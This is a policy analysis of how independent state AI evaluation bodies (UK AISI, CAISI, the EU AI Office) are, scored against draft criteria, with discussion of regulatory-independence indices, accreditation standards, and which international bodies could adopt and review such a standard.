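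CAISI's publications have changed too. In 2024 it and UK AISI published their joint tests of American models. In autumn 2025, after it was renamed, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek behind American ones on performance and security. That finding may well be right, but a report that suits the tester's own government is poor evidence of independence. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, so it fails the publication criterion.

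In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary memoranda that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Because the agreements were voluntary, the centre fails the draft criterion, even though the White House has much more informal influence over American companies than the British government does.

The centre meets the criterion on staff interests, which is its one clear strength. The criminal law that bars federal employees from working on a company's case while they are seeking a job there also applies if they hold a stake in the company. A separate law limits how former employees may lobby their old agency.

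The centre scores "no public evidence" on two criteria. It has no permanent leader, and the terms on which one would serve aren't public. The administration also hasn't published the framework for testing models that it finalised in August, so outsiders can't tell who chooses the tests.

The centre's mark for direct reporting is "not met", though this was the hardest mark to decide. The White House has asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, and an assessor could fairly count that as direct reporting to the top of government. But the request came from the White House, no published rule governs the arrangement, and it seems at least as likely to be used to send instructions to the centre as to receive warnings from it. Outside review is also "not met", because the House Science Committee considered the centre's future in June but did not review its independence.

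### The EU AI Office

The AI Office looks strong on paper. The AI Act sets its task, compels providers to grant access, and lets the Office evaluate a model without the provider's consent, so it meets the criteria on legal basis, access and control of tests. (An American export ban could still interrupt access, but that would not be the company's choice.)

It also meets the criterion on staff interests. EU staff rules bar officials from holding interests in companies subject to their institution's authority if the interests might impair their independence. Officials who want to take a new job within two years of leaving must inform their institution, which can forbid the job if it conflicts with their recent work.

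The same staff rules count against the Office on the head's job security. The Commission can move a director to another post or retire one "in the interests of the service", even without misconduct. The head of the Office also has no fixed term of the kind that Basel calls for in bank supervision.

The Office also fails on conflicting duties. The Commission set it up with some units to enforce rules and others to support research, innovation and the use of AI. The same organisation is therefore supposed to help Europe's AI industry grow and decide whether one of its companies has broken the law. This conflict is within the Office itself, unlike in Japan, where the promoter was above the nuclear agency in the ministry.

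The EU AI Office partly meets the funding criterion. The EU sets its budget seven years at a time, which protects the Commission's total, but the Commission decides the Office's share. The Office started with a reported €46.5 million and a plan for about 140 staff. These figures date from 2024, so they don't show whether it now has more testers than UK AISI. A fair comparison would also need a current staff count for CAISI.

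The Office scores "partly met" on publication. It can reach and report a finding without the provider's consent, but the Act obliges it to protect trade secrets and does not require it to say when it has left something out. It reports through its department, not directly to the European Parliament or the Commission's president. The Act requires the Commission to evaluate how the Office is working by August 2028 and to report to Parliament and the member states. The Office therefore scores "partly met" on outside review, since the date is fixed but the reviewer is the Commission, which the Office is part of.

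### The totals, and what a double weight does to them

In the totals, "met" counts as two points, "partly met" as one and "not met" as zero. "No public evidence" counts as zero in the lower total and two in the upper, so each body with a gap in its evidence gets a range.

| Criterion | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal basis | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 2. Head | No public evidence | No public evidence | Not met |
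| 3. Funding | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| 4. No conflicting duty | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| 5. Staff interests | Partly met | Met | Met |
| 6. Access | Not met | Not met | Met |
| 7. Control of tests | Partly met | No public evidence | Met |
| 8. Publication | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
| 9. Direct reporting | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| 10. Outside review | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |
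| **Total out of 20** | **7 to 9** | **2 to 6** | **11** |
| **Total out of 22, with access counted twice** | **7 to 9** | **2 to 6** | **13** |

Counting access twice is easy to defend, since a tester that can't access a model has nothing to report. It doesn't change the ranking, but it raises the AI Office from 55% of the available points to 59% and reduces UK AISI's lower total from 35% to 32%, so the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 27.

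A drafter who worried more about governments would choose different weights. UK AISI scores higher than the AI Office on conflicting duties and direct reporting. If both of those criteria counted three times, the two bodies would tie at 11 points out of 28, using UK AISI's lower total. The weights should therefore be fixed before anyone scores a body, because otherwise the assessor could choose weights that favor a particular one.

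Splitting the total by source of pressure is more informative than changing the weights. The criteria on staff interests, access, control of tests and publication mostly concern pressure from companies. On these, the AI Office scores 7 out of 8, UK AISI 3, and CAISI between 2 and 4. The criteria on legal basis, the head, funding, conflicting duties and direct reporting concern pressure from governments. On these, the AI Office scores 3 out of 10, UK AISI between 3 and 5, and CAISI at most 2. The AI Office leads UK AISI only because it is better protected against companies, so its total of 11 is not useful for judging whether it could resist a commissioner.

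### How political scientists measure formal independence

Researchers have scored regulators this way for more than two decades. The best-known index, from the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002), runs from 0 (no formal independence) to 1 (complete formal independence).

The index has five parts: the status of the agency's head, the status of its board members, its relations with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. A coder reads the law and answers multiple-choice questions, with a fixed score for each answer. For example, a term of more than eight years for the head scores 1, a five-year term scores 0.6, and no fixed term scores 0. The coder averages the scores within each part, then averages the five parts with equal weight.

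The part on financial and organisational autonomy has four questions, and UK AISI's public documents allow a rough answer to each.

| Question | Evidence on UK AISI | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the money come from? | The government | 0 | 0 |
| Who controls the budget? | The parent department | 0 | 0 |
| Who decides the internal organisation? | Ministers choose its parent, but the institute has its own start-up style of working | 0 | 0.5 |
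| Who runs personnel policy? | Civil service rules apply, but the institute recruits its own specialists | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **0.25** |

Two reasonable coders could disagree by a quarter of the scale on this part, which would move the index by 0.05. That is small compared with the difference between a ministry department and a strong regulator, but it's enough to reorder bodies with similar scores.

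The index suits AI testers poorly for two more important reasons. A body with only an advisory role scores 0 on regulatory powers, so UK AISI could never exceed 0.8 however well the law protected its findings. The index measures independence from politicians, so an agency funded by industry fees gets full marks for the source of its money. A private evaluator that took all its income from the developer under test would also get full marks.

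Hanretty and Koop object instead to the arbitrary values and equal weights. In *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* (2012), they treat independence as a hidden quality, like a pupil's ability in mathematics, and each legal provision as an exam question. Some provisions are common even among weakly protected agencies, while others appear almost only in the laws of strongly protected ones. A statistical model uses the pattern of provisions across agencies to estimate how much each provision reveals about independence, and gives every agency a score with a margin of error.

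This method is better when there are many agencies to compare. It would not work yet for state AI institutes, because the Network has only ten members and the model needs many more cases to estimate which provisions matter. For now, a drafter will have to choose the weights by argument and publish the reasons.

### Whether the law predicts behaviour

Studies of regulators disagree about how far formal independence leads to actual independence. Martino Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) compared 16 Western European agencies and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Actual independence depended partly on an agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators, and the number of political actors who could block a change to its position.

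Hanretty and Koop reached a more encouraging result in *Shall the law set them free?*, which covered the larger set of agencies whose chief executives' appointments they had studied. Judged by those appointments, agencies with stronger legal protection were also more independent of politics. Both findings can be true, because legal protection may help on average and still fail in particular agencies. A comparison of 16 cases is much better at finding those exceptions than at measuring the average.

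In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016), Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 top appointments in 16 Western European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more formal independence. This is probably because a government has more reason to put an ally in charge of an agency it can't give orders to. The draft criterion on the head deals with removal and would not catch this. A drafter could add a requirement for a published selection process with outsiders on the panel.

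This evidence all comes from regulators with legal powers, mostly in industries such as energy and telecoms, and the studies focus on independence from politicians. Nobody has comparable data on how testers behave towards companies that can deny them access. Still, Maggetti's result on networks is mildly encouraging for state institutes, because they already belong to a network. Foreign colleagues who work closely with testers would notice if the testers' methods suddenly changed.

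### How a score goes wrong

The AI Office's "met" for legal basis overstates how well the Office itself is protected. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and any reference in the law to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The law therefore protects the task very well but hardly protects the Office. The Commission could reorganise the Office, merge its enforcement staff with the units that support industry, or replace its director without changing the mark. An assessor should explain this limit in a sentence beside the mark, as Basel's assessors do.

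Missing evidence can do more damage. CAISI's range runs from 2 to 6 because two documents aren't public. A lenient assessor who assumed the unpublished terms were probably fine would triple its score and put it one point behind UK AISI's lower total. Leaving out the unknown criteria and calculating a percentage of the rest would also reward CAISI for publishing less, raising its score from 10% to 12.5%. Gilardi's index has a similar problem. It gives 0.33 to a law with no provision on dismissing the head and 0 to a law that explicitly lets the government dismiss the head at will, though in practice the government may be just as free to do so under either law.

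The safest rule is to report the lower total, show how far it is from the higher one, and list the missing documents. A body that objects to its score can then quickly improve it by publishing those documents.

The most serious error is averaging scores across the criteria. A tester that met nine of the ten criteria but couldn't publish anything without the developer's consent would score 18 out of 20, better than any of the three bodies here, but its reports would be worth little more than the developer's own.

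NISA, Japan's old nuclear agency, was backed by law and had inspectors who could enter the plants, so it would have scored well on legal basis and access. On conflicting duties, the draft would give it the same "partly met" as UK AISI, because the duty to promote nuclear power belonged to the ministry and energy agency above it. The 2007 reviewers excused that weakness. Given Fukushima, the draft should score any body whose parent has a promotional duty as "not met", which would cut UK AISI's lower total from 7 to 6.

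Minimum scores on some criteria work better than any set of weights. The standard could require a body to score at least "partly met" on conflicting duties, access, control of tests and publication before anyone may call it independent, whatever its total. All three bodies would fail. Under the stricter reading, UK AISI falls short on access and conflicting duties. CAISI falls short on those two and publication, and its control of tests is unproven. The AI Office falls short only on conflicting duties, and the Commission could fix that without new legislation by moving the units that promote AI to another part of the organisation.

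## Choosing who adopts the standard and who reviews against it

UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office would all fail the draft's minimum scores, so the governments behind them have a reason to prefer a weaker standard or none. The standard needs an adopter that can get those governments to accept it, and reviewers who will apply it honestly. These can be different organisations. For example, the Basel Committee writes the banking principles, and IMF and World Bank staff grade compliance with them.

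### Five possible adopters

| Adopter | Mandate | Members and absentees | Experience of reviewing states | Likely speed | Work on evaluators so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | The science of testing AI | Nine countries and the EU, without China | None | One to two years | Guidance on test methods, with no rule on independence |
| OECD | Economic and policy cooperation | Mostly wealthy countries, without China, Kenya or Singapore | Long | About a year for a voluntary text | Yearly questionnaire for developers |
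| New agency like the IAEA | Whatever its treaty says | Could include China | None at first | Many years | None |
| ISO and IEC | Voluntary technical standards | Most countries, including China and the US | None | About three years | Standards for laboratories and inspectors, and a proposal on AI test methods |
| EU | Binding law for companies selling in the EU | 27 countries, without the US, the UK or China | Its own members only | Months | Proposal to score external evaluators |

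The Network's members know the work best, but they would be writing rules for themselves. They took 20 months after their founding meeting to produce a first guide on automated tests, a subject on which no government had much to lose, and agreeing on a standard for independence would be harder. In February 2026 NIST announced that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, so the US probably wouldn't support a standard that CAISI would fail. A rule for private evaluators alone would be easier to agree on, because no member would have to meet it.

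The OECD has much more practice in judging governments. Countries that join its 1997 convention against foreign bribery must accept regular reviews by the other members, and a working group publishes the reports. The OECD could start from its own guidance on independent regulators. It also works fairly quickly, since it published the first Hiroshima questionnaire 11 months after G7 ministers committed to it. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's website, calls for "qualified examiners" and suggests learning from assurance in financial services. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to its recommendations, and in 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. But the OECD works by consensus, so the US could weaken or block a text.

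Creating a new agency would take the longest. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, the IAEA began work in 1957, and it started reviewing national regulators decades later. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI considered a similar agency for AI but did not recommend one yet. The UN has since set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in April 2026 the OECD sent it suggestions for making countries' approaches compatible.

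A new agency is attractive because China might join. China belongs to the IAEA and has hosted its reviews, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation of its own. But the standard might have to leave more out for China to accept it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which China has accepted, doesn't mention political pressure.

ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, already include China and the US. National bodies vote on each draft, so no single government has a veto. ISO and IEC's work on AI evaluation has concentrated on methods. For example, Singapore has proposed a standard on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. But the two organizations don't review governments, and ministers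 are unlikely to let a voluntary technical standard determine how they appoint or dismiss an official.

The EU could act fastest because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement. The AI Office already has a draft system for scoring external evaluators, and American developers that sell in Europe have to take it seriously. A good European score might help an evaluator win work elsewhere. But the EU has no authority over UK AISI or CAISI. It would also struggle to write a rule against promotional duties, because the AI Office has such duties itself.

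No adopter covers everything, so it makes sense to split the standard. The OECD is best placed to adopt the criteria on governments, such as funding and the head's job security, because its members already accept reviews of their institutions. ISO and IEC suit the criteria on evaluators' ties to developers, with the EU as the quicker alternative. China is not an OECD member, so it would take part only in the second half. Its counterpart to the state institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, would escape OECD review, although people around the world use Chinese models.

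### Peers or outside graders

Peer review by invitation works best with a large pool of reviewers. Japan's 2026 nuclear review team came from 17 countries. The Network has only ten members, and they depend on one another. A British reviewer of CAISI would know that the US government had interrupted UK AISI's access to American models in September, and might write a gentler report as a result.

An outside institution has less to lose by being blunt, as the IMF's treatment of Switzerland suggests, but no such institution yet has staff who grade AI testers. The ten draft criteria would be light enough for a small institute, especially if assessors could answer most of them from public documents.

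The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, combines the two methods. Officials from other member countries assess each member with help from a secretariat housed at the OECD, and the whole membership then debates the report. Each country gets one set of ratings for its laws and another for how well they work in practice. Readers can therefore see whether the problem is in the laws or in how they work, which Basel's single grade for independence can't show. China is a member, so it has accepted graded peer review in at least one field. Countries with poor results can end up on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of them, and a review of AI testers would have no comparable penalty.

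### How accreditation works

Accreditation is the usual way to check private laboratories and inspectors, and it involves a chain of checks:

1. A laboratory chooses a standard and a scope, the list of tests for which it wants recognition.
2. The national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines the laboratory's documents and watches its staff work.
3. If the laboratory passes, the accreditor issues a certificate for that scope only. It repeats the checks at intervals and can withdraw the certificate.
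4. Accreditors from other countries assess the accreditor against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies.
5. Accreditors that pass can sign a mutual recognition arrangement and accept results from the laboratories that other signatories have accredited.

A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, runs the arrangement. ILAC, the laboratory accreditors' association, and the IAF, its counterpart for certification, merged to form it. The new body became fully operational on 1 January 2026, according to *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026), published by NATA, Australia's accreditor. ILAC says one arrangement will cover everything the two older ones did. UKAS summarises the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

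IntuitionLabs' *ISO/IEC 17025*, a guide for laboratories, reports more than 114,600 accredited laboratories by 2024 and lists China's accreditor among those that have passed peer evaluation. A Chinese laboratory's results can therefore already be accepted abroad, which no agreement on AI testing offers.

The standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), or ISO/IEC 17025. It requires impartiality, defined as "presence of objectivity", meaning that the laboratory has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them. The drafters took this definition from a standard for certification bodies and deleted "independence" from its list of related terms. NIST's *Impartiality*, an entry in a glossary for forensic scientists, reprints the definition and the note about the deletion. The deletion fits the standard's purpose,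 because a factory's own laboratory can earn accreditation under it.

Under clause 4.1, a laboratory must not let "commercial, financial or other pressures" compromise its impartiality. "Other pressures" could include pressure from a minister. The laboratory must also keep checking for risks from its own relationships and those of its staff, including ownership, finances and contracts, and be able to show how it removes or reduces any it finds. But the laboratory first judges what counts as a risk, and under the standard such relationships don't necessarily create one.

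ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, classifies them by independence. Until this year it had three types. Type A bodies were independent of everyone involved, type B bodies inspected only for their own parent organisation, and type C bodies could inspect for others even if they belonged to a company that designed or sold the items. The March 2026 edition has only type A and type non-A, a change that European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* (2026) describes as a way to reduce ambiguity. Accredited bodies have three years to switch, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

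NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) sets out the new requirements. A type A body, its staff and the legal entity it belongs to can't design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the items the body inspects or "similar competitive items". The body also can't be linked to a company that does, through shared owners, board members, managers or contracts, if the link lets the company influence an inspection. These rules cover a developer's rivals, which AEF-1's ban on control does not. A non-A body needs only safeguards that separate inspection from its other work and, with some exceptions, different people to make and inspect an item.

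The non-A category is very broad, and one of the first accreditations in AI shows why that is a problem. *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025), from the American accreditor ANAB, lists the chip company NVIDIA as a "Type C (second party) body" under the old edition. Much of the listed work is checking whether products meet NVIDIA's own safety requirements, though it also covers international rules for vehicles. In June, ANAB (2026) announced that it had accredited NVIDIA's inspection laboratory for robots and other physical AI systems, under a headline about "Advancing Independent Assurance". ANAB is independent of NVIDIA, and its check on the laboratory's competence may be excellent, but a customer could easily and wrongly conclude that the laboratory is independent of NVIDIA too.

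### Accrediting a state AI institute

A state institute could apply for accreditation today, since ISO/IEC 17025 is open to any organisation that does laboratory work, whatever its size. Setting the scope of accreditation would be harder, because an accreditor needs settled methods to check. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science might support a narrow scope for automated capability tests, and Network members' joint tests resemble the comparisons between laboratories that accreditors use to check results. But the guide doesn't specify which steps a tester with little money should prioritise, so an assessor would have trouble deciding whether a small institute's omissions were acceptable. The guide also doesn't cover red-teaming or tests of AI agents, which matter most for dangerous models.

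The inspection standard would oddly class UK AISI as non-A, the same as an inspection unit inside a developer. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which also handles the government's adoption of AI, so on a strict reading its parent buys and uses the items it inspects. Even METR might fail a literal reading of type A, because it uses developers' models to analyse data.

The confidentiality rules are a more practical obstacle. Under the 2026 inspection standard, information from an inspection is confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, or a law or contract provides for disclosure. The client is whoever requested the inspection, which is often the developer for a private evaluator and would arguably be the government for a state institute. A state institute would therefore need a law or agreement allowing disclosure before it could publish a finding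 its minister disliked without losing its accreditation.

Of the ten draft criteria, accreditation would directly examine staff interests and part of the control of tests. It would also provide an outside review at fixed intervals, but mainly of competence. It would not examine the institute's legal basis, the head's job security, the budget or the developer's power to end access. The last gap is especially serious, because an institute could run every test perfectly and still never get access to the model that most needed testing.

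American crime laboratories had the same gap. In 2009 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences recommended accreditation for all of them. It also recommended removing public laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors, which accreditation alone would not have done.

Existing AI schemes don't resolve these questions. UKAS gave its first accreditation in the field to BSI, for certifying how companies manage their AI, not for testing models. Singapore's scheme does cover testers. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* checks a firm's technical competence, track record, finances, capacity and scope of business, but not its independence from the company under test. Certificates last 12 months, and the foundation has already named the first accredited firms. These firms test companies' applications, so the omission does less harm than it would for frontier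 models, but other countries may copy the criteria.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

Under accreditation, a developer can still choose the friendliest accredited evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes taking that choice away. They want a new US federal body to do four things:

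- oversee AI auditing firms directly;
- accredit them against minimum standards;
- fund a market that new firms can enter, using fees that AI companies opt in to paying;
- assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary.

Their models include crash tests, aircraft certification, and the audits of public companies, whose auditors answer to an independent board under government oversight.

Neutral assignment is the best answer so far to Bak-Coleman's hardest objection, that evaluators hold back criticism because they want to be invited again. If the clearinghouse assigns the next job, a harsh report does much less harm to the evaluator's chances of getting it. The developer can still limit what the evaluator sees, so some incentive to hold back remains. Few evaluators can test frontier models, so a neutral assigner would often have only one or two suitable candidates.

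The opt-in fee is the weak point because a company that dislikes its auditors could stop paying and go back to hiring its own. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect recent laws in the EU, California, New York and Connecticut to make evaluation central to AI governance. That would give companies a reason to stay, but only if the laws required an assigned auditor.

The clearinghouse would also need protection from the government. The writers argue that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have limited the expertise and independence of federal agencies, and that Congress should therefore have agencies oversee private auditors. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, so a president who could replace its leaders could influence which firms it accredited and which auditor it assigned to each company. CAISI's history makes such influence plausible.

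The Federation published the proposal on 28 September 2026, a day before the White House Accord, under which companies will choose their own auditors.

### The case for waiting

The simplest argument against adopting a standard now is that state institutes change too quickly to judge. Since June 2025, UK AISI has changed departments, and the American centre and the Network have changed names. Japan's latest nuclear review took about two years from request to visit. If a review of an AI institute took as long, the institute might no longer exist by the end of it.

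Supporters of early rules see the same speed as a reason to set them now. The AI Evaluator Forum letter cites "rapidly escalating AI capabilities and risks" to justify its conditions. The letter concerns evaluators inside companies, but the reasoning extends to state institutes. The draft criteria on funding, the head and publication apply whatever an institute's current task is, and they are meant to expose weaknesses such as a minister's power to change that task overnight. The objection is a good reason to avoid slow reviews, but a weak argument against the standard itself. A short yearly questionnaire, with a new review whenever a government changes an institute's role, would keep up well enough.

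Secrecy is a more serious objection, because state institutes test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the post on what evaluators should share, the Canadian institute defends withholding sensitive test data, as UK AISI explains. The US government interrupted UK AISI's access to American models, so it is very unlikely to let foreign officials read CAISI's files.

Supporters can reply that reviewers don't need the secrets to judge independence. In the illustrative scoring, public evidence was enough to decide 27 of the 30 marks. The other three concerned the terms of appointment at UK AISI and CAISI, which are not security secrets, and CAISI's testing framework, which might be. Supporters can also cite the Common Criteria arrangement as a precedent for cooperation on sensitive work. Under it, about 30 countries recognise each other's security evaluations of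 products such as firewalls and smart cards, and national security agencies run many of the schemes.

That precedent also shows the limits of cooperation, because the countries automatically accept only the less demanding levels of evaluation. A foreign reviewer of AI testers would face a similar limit with classified tests, since public documents can't show whether an official changed a finding. A domestic body with security clearance, such as a parliamentary intelligence committee or an inspector general, would have to check that part and publish its conclusion without the evidence. This is a reason to limit what foreign reviewers cover, but it doesn't affect most of the standard.

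The strongest objection to an early standard is that it may make weak practice look respectable. The announcement about NVIDIA's laboratory and the 2007 review of Japan's nuclear regulator are both warnings. Britain has chosen a slower route for private testers, partly because of a skills shortage described in DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Trusted third-party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the government considered certifying individuals, certifying processes and accrediting firms. It decided to start with individuals and treat the other two as longer-term goals. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, was working on the plan a year later.

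Supporters answer that a minimum standard can be raised later. The Forum's letter presents its conditions as the least that credible evaluation needs, and the Basel Committee has revised its principles as supervisors learned more. But revisions can be slow. The Committee's 2012 changes on independence came 15 years after the first edition of its principles, and the last two editions of the ISO and IEC inspection standard were 14 years apart. If the first edition of an AI standard treated disclosure as enough to resolve every conflict of interest, evaluators might work under that rule for a decade.

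Waiting won't prevent weak practice from settling in. American developers are hiring auditors this month, the AI Office is preparing to score evaluators, and California will designate verifiers. A drafter who starts in 2029 will find contracts and habits already in place, along with firms that profit from them. Most of the danger in adopting a standard early comes from the label "independent", so for the first three years reviewers could publish marks with reasons without certifying anyone. The adopter could also set the date of the first revision in the original text.
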